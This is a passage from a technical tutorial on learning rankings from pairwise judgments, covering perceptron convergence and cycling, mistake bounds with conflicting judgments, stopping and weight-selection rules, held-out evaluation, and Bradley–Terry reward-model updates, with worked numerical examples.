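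The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters for summaries and 13 billion for a helpful assistant. Another model, trained as an expert, played the user. The learner improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each summary. In the main comparison, the expert returned a complete text that was only slightly better than the draft. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

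| Task | Improved texts, no errors | Improved texts, some errors | Choice between two drafts, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

The last column shows the more usual method, in which the model writes both texts and someone picks the better one. The comparison doesn't show that an edit is more useful than a choice that takes the same effort, because the improved texts came from an expert model and contained knowledge that the learner's drafts lacked. But users of a writing assistant edit its text anyway, so their edits take no extra effort.

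As the learner got better, the simulated user found it harder to improve its drafts, and the share of wrong judgments rose above 35% for summaries and above 45% for the assistant. These errors did almost no harm, which seems to conflict with the instability that Raman and colleagues found. The errors were probably too small to matter much. When none of the expert's texts beat the draft, the simulated user returned the best of them, which was often nearly as good. Slack terms depend on how much utility an error loses, so many small errors can matter less than a few large ones. Real users might do more harm by introducing factual mistakes or editing in haste.

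An edit contains more than a judgment. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses edits in three ways. The model can imitate the edited text, learn that it is better than the draft, or learn to reduce the amount of editing needed. Imitation works well if users correct the whole draft, but if they fix only the worst sentence, the model learns to reproduce everything they left unchanged. Learning from the judgment avoids this problem because it uses only which version is better. However, a draft that the user accepts without changes provides no judgment, whereas the other two methods treat it as evidence of a good answer.

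No single method is best for all users, so Misra and colleagues train several models from the same logs and choose among them during use. For each new request, the system picks the model with the lowest average amount of editing so far, after subtracting a bonus for models it has rarely tried. In two writing tasks with simulated users, combining the methods worked better than relying on any one kind of feedback, and the system could adapt when new users edited differently from those in the logs. Training from logs gives up part of the coactive approach because an older model wrote the logged drafts. The comparisons reflect that model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.

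The size of an edit matters too. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked in an answer and explained why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time from left to right, and each version formed a pair with the next. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers or on comparisons of the original with a complete rewrite. Neighbouring versions differ in only one passage, so the judgment shows more precisely what was wrong. In a linear learner, the difference vector would contain little except the change the annotator asked for.

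## What the updates do when no scoring function fits

The perceptron stops only after a pass without mistakes. If no weight vector satisfies all the judgments, every pass contains at least one mistake and the updates never end. Mohri and Rostamizadeh note that real training data typically has no such vector.

### When judgments conflict

The exact condition for failure is Gordan's theorem, which Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, extend to margins. For difference vectors Δ₁, …, Δₙ, exactly one of these statements is true:

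- Some weight vector w gives w · Δⱼ > 0 for every j.
- Some numbers pⱼ ≥ 0, not all zero, give p₁Δ₁ + … + pₙΔₙ = 0.

They can't both be true, because the dot product of w with the sum would have to be both positive and zero. To show that one must be true, let v be the shortest weighted average of the difference vectors. If v is zero, the coefficients of that average are the numbers pⱼ. If v isn't zero, then v · Δ is at least ‖v‖² for every difference vector Δ, because otherwise mixing a little of Δ into v would produce a shorter average. So v satisfies every judgment when used as a weight vector.

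Ramdas and Peña show that, for separable judgments, the length of v is also the best possible margin. In the three-article example, the shortest average is half of (2, −1) plus half of (−1, 2), which is (0.5, 0.5). Its length is 0.71, the margin found earlier.

If no weights satisfy a set of judgments about items with d features, then positive multiples of at most d + 1 of the difference vectors add up to zero, and the judgments behind those vectors already conflict. For example, if no weights satisfy a million judgments about items with 20 features, then no weights satisfy some group of at most 21 of them.

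### Cycles and poor features

One cause of failure is a cycle, which no features can repair because its difference vectors always add up to zero.

The other cause is that the features can't express a consistent order, as when length was the only feature of an article. This can also happen with more features. Suppose a guest prefers white wine to red with fish, and red to white with beef. Two features, each 1 or 0, indicate whether a meal is fish and whether its wine is white.

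| Judgment | Preferred meal | Other meal | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish with white over fish with red | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Beef with red over beef with white | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

The difference vectors add up to zero, so no weights fit. The judgments don't form a cycle, since they concern four different meals. They conflict because a score that is linear in these two features adds the same amount for white wine with every dish. With a third feature, the product of the first two, the difference vectors become (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 0), and the weights (0, −1, 2) satisfy both judgments with a gap of 1.

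To find out which cause is at work, one can replace the features with one feature per item, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The weights are then the items' scores, so a linear score can express any order, and judgments that still conflict must contain a cycle. This is because a sum of zero now means that each item wins as often as it loses, counting each judgment pⱼ times. Every loser in these judgments therefore also wins in another, so following the losers from one judgment to the next eventually leads back to an earlier item. These features are useful only for this test, because they carry no information about new items.

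### The perceptron on a cycle

Let a, b and c have feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The learner starts at zero and checks the three judgments of the cycle in order.

| Judgment | Difference vector | Score gap before the check | Weights after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | (1, −1, 0) |
| b over c | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | (1, 0, −1) |
| c over a | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | (0, 0, 0) |

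The weights are back where they started, so every later pass is identical. The learner gets all three judgments wrong on every pass, although the weights (1, 0, −1) satisfy two of them.

### Why the weights can't grow forever

The weights don't always return to their starting point, but they can't run off to infinity either. Block and Levin (1970), in *On the boundedness of an iterative procedure*, proved this for any finite set of judgments, building on work by Efron in 1964 and by Minsky and Papert in 1969. For every such set there is a number K with

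‖wₖ‖ ≤ ‖w₀‖ + K

after any number of updates k, whichever mistakes the learner corrects and in whatever order. The convergence proof supplied only the limit √k · D, which keeps growing.

The reason is easiest to see for a learner that starts at zero and always corrects the worst mistake. Take any weight vector that the updates can produce, scale it to length one, and suppose that it always gets some judgment wrong by at least r. In the three-item cycle, r is 0.71. Without the scaling, the worst gap is then −r‖w‖ or lower, and correcting it changes the squared length of w by at most

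D² − 2r‖w‖.

The update shortens w if w is longer than D²/(2r), and otherwise can lengthen it by at most D. The length therefore never exceeds D + D²/(2r). For the cycle, this limit is 2.83, and the longest weight vector has length 1.41. *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026) proves a more general form of this limit, which also covers a learner that picks a correction close to the worst one because its scores are slightly wrong or out of date.

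The full theorem is harder to prove because the learner may correct mild mistakes first, and because r is zero if some judgments take no part in any conflict. Block and Levin used induction on the number of dimensions. Roughly, when the weight vector is very long, correcting a clear mistake shortens it, so only corrections almost perpendicular to it can lengthen it. Since there are finitely many difference vectors, the corrections that can lengthen a weight vector pointing near any given direction lie in a space with one dimension fewer, where the theorem already holds.

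Their proof gives no indication of the size of K. Sundgot and Gulliksen, in *The Perceptron Algorithm*, found a formula that builds it up one dimension at a time, starting from K₁ = D:

Kₘ₊₁ = √(D² + 2DKₘ cos ψₘ + Kₘ²) / sin ψₘ.

Here ψₘ is the smallest angle between a difference vector and the space spanned by m others, counting only linearly independent sets. The cycle's difference vectors span two dimensions and ψ₁ is 60°, so K is again 2.83. Small angles can make K very large because every step divides by a sine.

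### Repeating weights

If the features are whole numbers and the weights start at zero, every later weight vector also consists of whole numbers. Only finitely many such vectors have length K or less, so the learner must eventually return to an earlier one. If it checks the judgments in a fixed order, it then repeats the same sequence of weight vectors forever, as in the cycle.

With other features, the weights may never repeat. Suppose there is one feature and the two difference vectors are 1 and −√2. The weight stays between −√2 and 1 but never takes the same value twice, because no number of steps of 1 exactly cancels any number of steps of √2.

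A repeated weight vector proves that the judgments conflict, because the updates between the two visits add up to zero, which is Gordan's condition. A repeat is therefore a reason to stop training, but it may come far too late to be useful. With 20 features and K = 100, about 2.6 × 10³⁸ whole-number vectors are short enough for the learner to visit.

A long run without a repeat doesn't show whether a scoring function fits. Sundgot and Gulliksen construct separable sets, for which one does fit, that still take the perceptron a very large number of updates. Translated into pairwise judgments, one of these sets has only 32 judgments, about items with 32 yes-or-no features, and needs at least 4 × 8¹⁶ updates, or about 10¹⁵. Nabutovsky and Domany (1991), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, describe a modified perceptron rule that either finds a solution or establishes in finite time that none exists.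 The rule takes polynomial time in typical cases and exponential time in the worst case.

### What bounded weights are good for

When the data are inseparable, the perceptron never converges, but its weights stay bounded. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) points out that this boundedness theorem is a much more powerful result than non-convergence, which is often all that accounts of the perceptron mention. After T updates, the average correction is (w_T − w₀)/T, which shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/T because the weights are bounded. Herding, a method for generating artificial samples, relies on this by deliberately continuing to update, and the samples' average features approach the required values at the same rate.

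The theorem also means that conflicts among pairwise judgments can't disturb the rest of the order forever. If a judgment appears in no combination adding up to zero, a refinement of Gordan's theorem provides a vector u that has a positive dot product with that judgment's difference vector and a nonnegative one with all the others. Each update on the judgment raises u · w by a fixed amount, and no other update lowers it. Because the weights are bounded, u · w can't grow forever, so the judgment can cause only a limited number of updates, after which the learner always gets it right.

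Judgments that are part of a conflict have no such protection, and a single bad judgment can bring all the others into the conflict. Suppose the training set in the three-article example also contains the contradictory judgment "B over C", with difference vector (−1, −1), and the learner checks it last. The first three checks take the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1), as before. "B over C" then has a gap of −2, so the learner updates the weights back to (0, 0).

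Every pass therefore ends with all three articles tied, so the final weights can't be used to rank them. Earlier in each pass, the learner reaches the weights (1, 1), which satisfy three of the four judgments.

### A mistake bound for conflicting judgments

A fixed limit on the number of mistakes is impossible here, because each pass adds at least one. One can instead compare the learner with any fixed weight vector, including the best. Choose a vector u of length one and a required gap γ > 0. The hinge loss of u on a judgment, now measured from γ instead of 1, is

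ℓ = max(0, γ − u · Δ).

It is larger than γ if u ranks the pair the wrong way round. Let L be the total loss over all the checks in the run, so that a judgment checked in ten passes counts ten times. The number of mistakes k is then at most

((D + √(γL)) / γ)².

This bound goes back to Gentile (2003), in *The Robustness of the P-Norm Algorithms*, and Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2005), in *A New Perspective on an Old Perceptron Algorithm*. Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions*, give a short proof that changes only the overlap step of the convergence proof. By the definition of the loss, u · Δ ≥ γ − ℓ, so each update raises the overlap with u by at least γ − ℓ. After k updates from zero,

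u · wₖ ≥ kγ − L.

The limit on the length still holds, because the learner still updates only after mistakes. Together, the two steps give

kγ − L ≤ √k · D.

This is a quadratic inequality in √k, and solving it gives

√k ≤ (D + √(D² + 4γL)) / (2γ).

The root on the right is at most D + 2√(γL), which gives √k ≤ (D + √(γL))/γ, and squaring gives the bound.

If u satisfies every judgment with gap γ, then L is zero and the bound is the usual D²/γ². Otherwise, the bound grows with the number of training examples, as Rachkovskij and colleagues note for classifiers with many classes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh count losses only on the checks that cause an update, which can make L smaller.

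The four judgments about articles show how close the bound can be to the actual number of mistakes. With u = (1, 1)/√2 and γ = 0.71, the only loss comes from "B over C", whose gap is −1.41, so each pass adds 2.12 to L. After 100 passes, the bound is 419 mistakes and the learner has made 300. After 10,000 passes, the bound is about 31,100 and the learner has made about 30,000.

In the long run, the bound allows ℓ/γ mistakes for each violated judgment, which is three here. The update on "B over C" lowers the overlap with u by 1.41, and each correction on a good judgment raises it by 0.71. It therefore takes two corrections to offset the bad update, for a total of three mistakes.

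### Squared losses

Freund and Schapire had published a similar bound in 1999. It replaces √(γL) with Q, the square root of the sum of the squared losses:

k ≤ ((D + Q) / γ)².

Their proof makes the judgments separable by adding features. Each check gets an extra feature of its own, which has the value c in that check's difference vector and zero in all the others. The learner's mistakes don't change, because the weight for the extra feature is still zero when the learner makes that check. But u can now use the extra features to make up every shortfall, by giving each of them a weight of ℓ/c. The squared length of u becomes 1 + Q²/c², and the difference vectors have squared length at most D² + c². The ordinary convergence theorem then allows at most

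(D² + c²)(1 + Q²/c²) / γ²

mistakes. This is smallest when c² = DQ, where it equals the bound above.

The version with squared losses is better when γL is larger than Q². This happens when u ranks every pair correctly but leaves some gaps too small, because each loss is then below γ. Contradictions produce losses above γ, and squaring gives those losses more weight. After 100 passes over the four judgments about articles, the bound with squared losses is 1,100, although the learner has made only 400 checks.

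Shalev-Shwartz and Singer compared the two bounds on 10,000 artificial examples. The examples were separable with a margin of 0.15 before they flipped some of the labels at random. Once more than 3% of the labels were wrong, the bound with squared losses exceeded the number of examples, so it was meaningless. The bound with summed losses was clearly tighter. It was also slightly tighter when they added noise to the features instead of the labels.

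### When violations are few

Suppose a learner makes one pass through 100,000 judgments about items of length at most 1, so D is at most 2. Suppose also that some weight vector of length 1 ranks most of the pairs correctly with a gap of at least 0.1, and ranks the rest incorrectly by 0.1, for a loss of 0.2 each.

| Judgments violated | Most mistakes, summed losses | Most mistakes, squared losses |
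|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 | 900 | 1,166 |
| 500 | 2,665 | 4,189 |
| 5,000 | 14,400 | 26,057 |

With 50 violations, the learner gets at most 0.9% of the judgments wrong while learning. A few bad judgments can therefore do only limited harm, even though the separable bound no longer applies. With 5,000 violations, the guaranteed maximum rises to 14.4%, while the fixed weights get only 5% wrong.

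The size of the violations matters as well as their number. If the fixed weights rank a pair the wrong way round by g, the judgment can cause as many as 1 + g/γ mistakes in the long run. This limit is two mistakes in the table, but it would be 21 if g were 2, the largest possible gap. A wrong judgment about two very different items can therefore cause many more mistakes than one about two similar items.

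The bound can also help when the judgments are separable, because γ can be larger than the true margin. Suppose the margin is only 0.001 because of ten very close pairs, and every other pair has a gap of at least 0.1. The convergence theorem gives a limit of 4 million updates. With γ = 0.1, the ten close pairs add at most 1 to L in each pass, so the learner makes at most 536 mistakes in the first pass.

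## When to stop and which weights to keep

When no weights satisfy all the judgments, the perceptron never stops updating, and its last weights may be among its worst. Whoever trains it has to choose when to stop and which weight vector from the run to keep.

### Rules that use the training judgments

The simplest rule is to stop after a pass without mistakes. The weights don't change during such a pass, so they satisfy every judgment. If the judgments are separable, the mistake bound guarantees that such a pass will occur. With n judgments in a fixed order, any n correct checks in a row are enough, even if they start partway through the list. If even one judgment contradicts the others, no weights satisfy them all, and the rule never stops training.

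Limiting how many updates each judgment can cause forces training to end. *Noise Tolerant Variants of the Perceptron Algorithm* (Khardon and Wachman, 2007) tested limits from 5 to 80. A wrong judgment soon uses up its updates, while the learner can keep correcting its mistakes on other judgments. This works only if good judgments clearly outnumber bad ones. In the earlier example where "B over C" contradicts the other judgments about articles, three of the four judgments cause one update each in every pass, so they reach any limit together and the weights end at (0, 0).

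Another rule is to stop after D²/γ² updates, the most the learner can make if the judgments are separable with margin γ. The true margin is unknown, but one can set γ to the smallest margin worth having. With D = 2 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 40,000 updates. If the learner makes one more update, no weights satisfy all the judgments with a margin of 0.01.

A faster version of this test uses the fact that, after k updates from zero, the margin can be at most ‖wₖ‖/k. Training can stop as soon as this ratio falls below the chosen value, which happens just after the limit of D²/γ² updates at the latest, and often much sooner. With the four judgments about articles, the weights return to zero after three updates, so the ratio is zero, which proves that no weights fit. Under the plain limit, training could run for 50,000 updates. Neither version helps to choose which weights to keep.

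Training can also stop as soon as the learner solves its task, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, where a program could succeed without ordering every position correctly. This rule requires a clear test of success, which a ranking of articles usually lacks.

That experiment also ended training if the weights began to repeat. A learner that checks the judgments in a fixed order can detect a repeat by saving its weights after passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and comparing the weights after each later pass with the latest saved copy. However, a repeat can take far too long to appear.

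### Accuracy on held-out judgments

A more useful rule is to set some judgments aside, test the weights on them regularly, and stop when accuracy no longer rises. Shen and Joshi trained their parsing rerankers on 36,000 sentences and used 4,000 others to choose the number of passes.

The right number of passes depended on the update rule, so a number that suits one learner can't be assumed to suit another. Shen and Joshi's Algorithm 1, which updates after each wrong pair, overtrained quickly, and more passes made it worse on new sentences. Their Algorithm 2, which makes one combined update per sentence, was still stable after 3,000 passes. They suspect that frequent updates make the result more sensitive to the order of the training examples.

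Held-out accuracy is also only an estimate. With 1,000 independent held-out judgments and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of half a point is no reason to stop. Choosing the weights with the highest held-out accuracy also biases that estimate upward. If 100 weight vectors were equally good and the errors in their estimates were independent, the best one would look about 3 points better than it is. The real bias is smaller because all the vectors are tested on the same judgments, but the final accuracy should still be measured on a third set that wasn't used to choose the weights.

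For K tests on n independent judgments, all the estimates are within

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

of the true accuracies with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 tests and 10,000 judgments, this is 2 points at the 95% level. With 1,000 judgments it is more than 6.

### A long run of correct predictions

If new judgments keep arriving, the learner can be tested on the same judgments it learns from. It checks each new random pair once, updates after a mistake, and stops when the same weights have been right m times in a row.

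To find m, suppose that some weight vector gets more than a share ε of all pairs wrong. The probability that it gets m independent pairs right is less than

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

If the learner can make at most M mistakes, it uses at most M + 1 weight vectors, counting the first. The probability that any bad one among them passes the test is therefore at most (M + 1)e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

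m = (1/ε) ln((M + 1)/δ).

For M = 400 and ε = δ = 0.05, the result is 20 × ln(8,020), which rounds up to 180. If the learner stops after 180 correct predictions in a row, then with probability at least 95% its weights get at most 5% of new pairs wrong. The learner checks at most 401 weight vectors on at most 180 pairs each, so it needs at most 401 × 180 = 72,180 judgments.

If M is unknown, the required run can grow with each new weight vector. The i-th one has to be right

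mᵢ = (1/ε) ln(i(i + 1)/δ)

times in a row. The chance that it passes despite being bad is then at most δ/(i(i + 1)), and these chances add up to no more than δ, however many vectors there are. With the same ε and δ, the first vector needs a run of 74, the tenth 154 and the 401st 300. Not knowing M therefore costs less than a doubling of the run, even after 400 mistakes.

The pairs have to be new, because if the learner keeps drawing from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers only the judgments in that set. The rule also fails when people make mistakes. If they reverse 10% of their judgments at random, even a perfect scoring function has about a 6 in a billion chance of predicting 180 in a row correctly, so training would practically never stop.

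### The pocket algorithm

The last weights are a risky choice when judgments conflict, since the latest update may have come from a wrong one. Gallant (1990), in *Perceptron-based learning algorithms*, recommends the pocket algorithm for noisy or contradictory data. It runs the ordinary perceptron and keeps a second weight vector "in its pocket":

1. Draw a training judgment at random and check it.
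2. If the weights get it right, add one to the length of their current run. If this run is now the longest so far, copy the weights into the pocket.
3. If they get it wrong, update them and start a new run from zero.

After training, the learner uses the pocket weights. In the example with four judgments about articles, these are (1, 1) if the learner checks the judgments in order.

Weights can get a long run of judgments right by luck. Weights that satisfy 90% of the judgments have a 12% chance of getting 20 random ones right, and weights that satisfy 80% have a 1.2% chance. If the learner visits the worse weights more than ten times as often, a run of 20 is more likely to come from them. To guard against this, the ratchet version copies weights into the pocket only if they satisfy more of the training judgments than the pocket weights do. This check takes a full pass through the judgments,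 but the learner needs it only when the current run beats the record.

As the number of random draws grows, the probability that the pocket contains weights satisfying as many training judgments as possible approaches one. The original proof required whole-number or rational features, and a later one removed that restriction. With the ratchet, the pocket reaches such weights after finitely many steps and keeps them. Neither result limits how long this takes, and a fast general guarantee is unlikely because the problem is NP-hard. According to the comments in *pocket.m*, a program that implements the ratchet version, Gallant's rule of thumb is to continue if the pocket weights changed during the last 80% of the steps.

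Khardon and Wachman credit Kearns and colleagues with a 1987 proof that the weights with the longest run also have guaranteed accuracy on new examples. In Khardon and Wachman's experiments, which didn't use the ratchet, these weights were unreliable. On one set of handwritten digits, these weights classified 81.7% correctly, compared with 85.2% for the last weights.

### Voting and averaging

A learner can combine all its weight vectors instead of choosing one. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, give each weight vector wᵢ a count cᵢ of the checks it survived. To compare two new items, the learner has each wᵢ cast cᵢ votes for the item it scores higher. Good weights tend to survive longer, so they get more votes.

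The average is simpler:

w̄ = (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₖwₖ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ).

The learner can compute the average weight vector from a running total and then discard the individual vectors. Voting requires keeping all of them, but with kernels it takes little more computation than using the last weights, because each vector differs from the previous one by a single update.

Another reason to prefer averaging to voting for pairwise judgments is that a vote may not produce a ranking. Suppose three weight vectors have one vote each and rank three items as a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Two rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a, so the majority vote is a cycle. The averaged weights can't produce a cycle because they give each item a single score.

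The four judgments about articles show that the average can also do worse. The table gives the results when the learner checks the judgments in the same order on every pass.

| Weights used | Ranking | Judgments satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Last, (0, 0) | all tied | 0 of 4 |
| Longest run, (1, 1) | C, A, B | 3 of 4 |
| Vote | C, A, B | 3 of 4 |
| Average, (1, 0.25) | A, C, B | 2 of 4 |

The weights (2, −1) last half as long as (1, 1), but they put A ahead of C by 4 points, while (1, 1) puts C ahead by only 1. Unlike a vote, the average takes the size of these gaps into account.

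With more data, the difference between voting and averaging nearly disappears. Freund and Schapire trained one classifier per digit on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and tested the classifiers on 10,000 others. They used either the pixels alone or a kernel that also covers products of up to four pixels. These are the test errors, averaged over ten random orders of the training images.

| Weights used | Pixels, 1 pass | Pixels, 10 passes | Kernel, 1 pass | Kernel, 30 passes |
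|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 8.5% | 8.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Average | 8.7% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Last | 14.7% | 13.5% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| From a random moment | 15.7% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 1.8% |

Better features helped more than any way of combining weights. With pixels alone, the images are far from separable, and combining the weights gives about 40% fewer errors than using the last weights. With the kernel, mistakes become rare and the learner's weights almost stop changing, so after 30 passes the choice of weights hardly matters.

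Khardon and Wachman generated sets of 600 examples with 50 features, varied the noise by reversing some of the labels at random, and measured accuracy by cross-validation.

| Labels reversed | Last weights | Longest run | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 5% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| 15% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 25% | 59.9% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

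Some of the test labels were reversed too, so with 25% noise even a perfect classifier would score only about 75%. The vote was better than the last weights on 59 of the 150 artificial datasets, worse on 12 and equal on the rest.

Combining the weights also makes the result less dependent on chance. After training on 20,000 examples from census records, the last weights averaged 76.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, while the vote averaged 84.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 75.9%.

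Updating whenever the gap is below a threshold, instead of only after mistakes, helped about as much as voting. With 5% noise and a threshold chosen by cross-validation within the training data, the last weights reached 87.7%. Khardon and Wachman found this surprising because the threshold was not designed for noise. Combining the two methods helped little more and sometimes did harm. Voting is easier to use because it has no setting to tune. All these experiments concern classification, but a pairwise learner runs the same algorithm on difference vectors, so the findings about the last weights should carry over.

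### From few mistakes to few errors on new pairs

A learner that makes few mistakes during training must have had good weights for much of the time. Freund and Schapire turn this into a guarantee with a method by Helmbold and Warmuth. Suppose that N + 1 judgments come independently from the same source, and that the learner makes M mistakes on average in one pass through them. At a randomly chosen position in the sequence, the probability of a mistake is then M/(N + 1). The judgment at that position is new to the learner, which has trained only on the ones before it. Therefore, if one trains on N judgments and uses the weights from a random moment of the pass, the probability of getting a new judgment wrong is also at most

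M/(N + 1).

The limit is twice as high for the vote, because the vote can be wrong at most twice as often as weights from a random moment. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the individual votes are wrong, so weights from a random moment would be wrong with probability at least one half. In the digit experiment, the vote was wrong much less often than the limit allows.

This guarantee, unlike the one for the final weights of a separable run, allows for conflicting judgments, because M can come from the mistake bound based on hinge losses. In the earlier example, the best weights violated 500 of the 100,000 judgments, and the learner made at most 2,665 mistakes. On average, weights from a random moment therefore get at most 2.7% of new judgments wrong, and the vote gets at most 5.3% wrong.

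The guarantee covers a single pass. Extra passes add mistakes, which seems to be a theoretical reason to stop after one, but Freund and Schapire's error rates kept falling with more passes, and they could not explain why.

A different kind of guarantee applies to whichever weights one keeps, after any number of passes. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, gives a bound based on the share of training judgments whose score gap is at most ρ. For weights of length at most 1 and items of length at most R, the error on new judgments exceeds this share by at most

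4R/(ρ√N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a million judgments, the excess is about 4 points at the 95% level. With 10,000 judgments it is 41 points, which makes the bound nearly useless.

### Pairs that share an item

These guarantees again assume independent judgments. Mohri distinguishes pairs drawn separately, which are independent, from pairs made by comparing the items in one collected set with each other, which are not.

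Measured error can be much less precise when the test pairs share paintings than when they are independent. Suppose that one painting in ten has a quality the features miss, and that the learner gets every pair containing such a painting wrong. The true error rate is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the learner is tested on all 1,225 pairs among fifty new paintings, the measured error is 12% when three of the fifty have that quality and 26% when seven do. Both outcomes are quite likely. An estimate from 1,225 independent pairs would rarely be off by more than 2 points, but the standard error here is 7.6 points, about the same as for 26 independent pairs.

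Wang and colleagues show that the usual proof fails when the learner compares each new item with all the earlier ones. The proof requires each new example to be independent of the weights it is used to test, but only one item in each pair is new, and the weights already depend on the other.

The simple solution is to use each item once, pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The standard proof then applies, but 1,000 items give only 500 pairs instead of 499,500. Wang and colleagues note that such learners have also done worse in experiments than those that remember earlier items.

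They therefore prove a new guarantee for learners that use all the pairs. It uses the average loss of the current weights when each new item is paired with all the earlier ones, which is easy to compute during training. They leave out the first part of the run, when there are too few earlier items for a reliable test. The average over the rest of the run, plus an allowance for chance, is an upper limit on the average expected loss of the weight vectors. If the loss is convex, like the hinge loss, the limit also holds for the average of the weight vectors, because its loss is never higher than the average of their separate losses. For other losses, they select the weight vector that does best on the items that come after it, with a penalty if few of these remain.

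In this guarantee, the allowance for chance shrinks with more items, not with more pairs. The guarantee is also very cautious and can't replace a test on held-out data. For 20 features and items of length 1, one version needs more than 800,000 items to limit the allowance to 0.1 at the 95% level.

### Splitting the held-out judgments

Held-out accuracy has the same problem if the split is careless. The easiest split sets aside a random fifth of the judgments, which leaves most of the items in them also appearing in training. An extreme case is a learner whose only features are the identities of the items, one feature per painting. If the judgments are consistent, it can infer most of the held-out comparisons among fifty paintings from the others, so its held-out accuracy will be high. But it gives every new painting a score of zero, so it can't rank two new paintings. Learners with many features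 can partly do the same by recognizing individual items from unusual combinations of features.

The problem is worse when several people judge each pair. If each pair has five judgments and a random 20% of all judgments are held out, a held-out judgment's pair also appears in training with probability 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The test then mostly measures whether people agree about pairs the learner has already seen.

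Splitting by item avoids this. Setting aside ten of the fifty paintings leaves 780 pairs for training and 45 for testing. The other 400 pairs each combine an old painting with a new one. They belong in neither the training set nor the test set, but they can be used to test separately how well the learner places a new item among known ones. Shen and Joshi avoided this problem by setting aside whole sentences, along with all their candidate analyses.

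If the scores are meant to predict the judgments of other people, some annotators have to be held out of training as well. Suppose three annotators provide all the judgments and all of them like long answers. A learner that favours length will then do well on their held-out judgments even if most readers prefer short answers, and the error can be detected only with judgments from other people.

Holding out both items and people leaves many judgments unused. If five experts each judge all 1,225 pairs, setting aside ten paintings and one expert leaves 3,120 of the 6,125 judgments for training and 45 for testing. Repeating the procedure with different paintings and experts held out and averaging the results makes better use of the data.

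The best split depends on what the scores are for. If a museum only wants to finish ranking the same fifty paintings with the same experts, a random split of the pairs is the right test. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so a random split will usually make it look better than it is.

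## Graded updates and today's reward models

A perceptron update does not depend on how far apart the two scores are. If the preferred item leads, whether by 0.01 or by 100, there is no update, and if it trails by either amount, the update is the same. Developers of reward models use a graded update, which grows with the size of the error and never quite reaches zero. They derive it from the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the probability of each judgment.

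### From probabilities to an update

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. It sets the probability that a person prefers a to b at

P(a over b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Equal scores therefore mean a 50% chance, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a deficit of 2 means 12%.

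To fit the model, the learner looks for the weights that make the observed judgments most probable. This is the same as minimizing the logistic loss, which for one judgment is

−ln p, with p = σ(w · Δ),

where p is the probability that the current weights give to the judgment. The slope of −ln σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)), so a small step downhill is

w ← w + η(1 − p)Δ.

This is the perceptron's update multiplied by 1 − p, the probability the model assigned to the opposite judgment. Liu and colleagues note that, for linear scores, the procedure is logistic regression on difference vectors.

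The table shows the number that multiplies ηΔ in three update rules. The hinge rule here requires a gap of 1.

| Score gap before the update | Bradley–Terry | Hinge | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge rule is the threshold rule that Shen and Joshi used. It makes either a full update or none, like the perceptron, but it also updates when the preferred item wins only narrowly, as the Bradley–Terry rule does.

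One formula connects the Bradley–Terry, hinge and perceptron rules. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider the multiplier σ(β(γ − gap)), which is the Bradley–Terry multiplier when β = 1 and γ = 0. As β grows, the multiplier approaches 1 for gaps below γ and 0 for gaps above it, which is the hinge rule. With γ = 0, the limit is the perceptron rule, except at exact ties. With γ = 0 and β = 10, the multiplier is 0.993 for a gap of −0.5 and 0.007 for a gap of 0.5. Multiplying all of a Bradley–Terry learner's weights by ten has the same effect on the multiplier, so the learner behaves more like a perceptron as its weights grow.

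The three articles from the worked example show the graded rule in action, with η = 1.

| Judgment | Gap before the update | 1 − p | Weights after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0 | 0.50 | (1, −0.5) |
| C over A | −2 | 0.88 | (0.12, 1.26) |
| C over B | 1.38 | 0.20 | (0.32, 1.46) |

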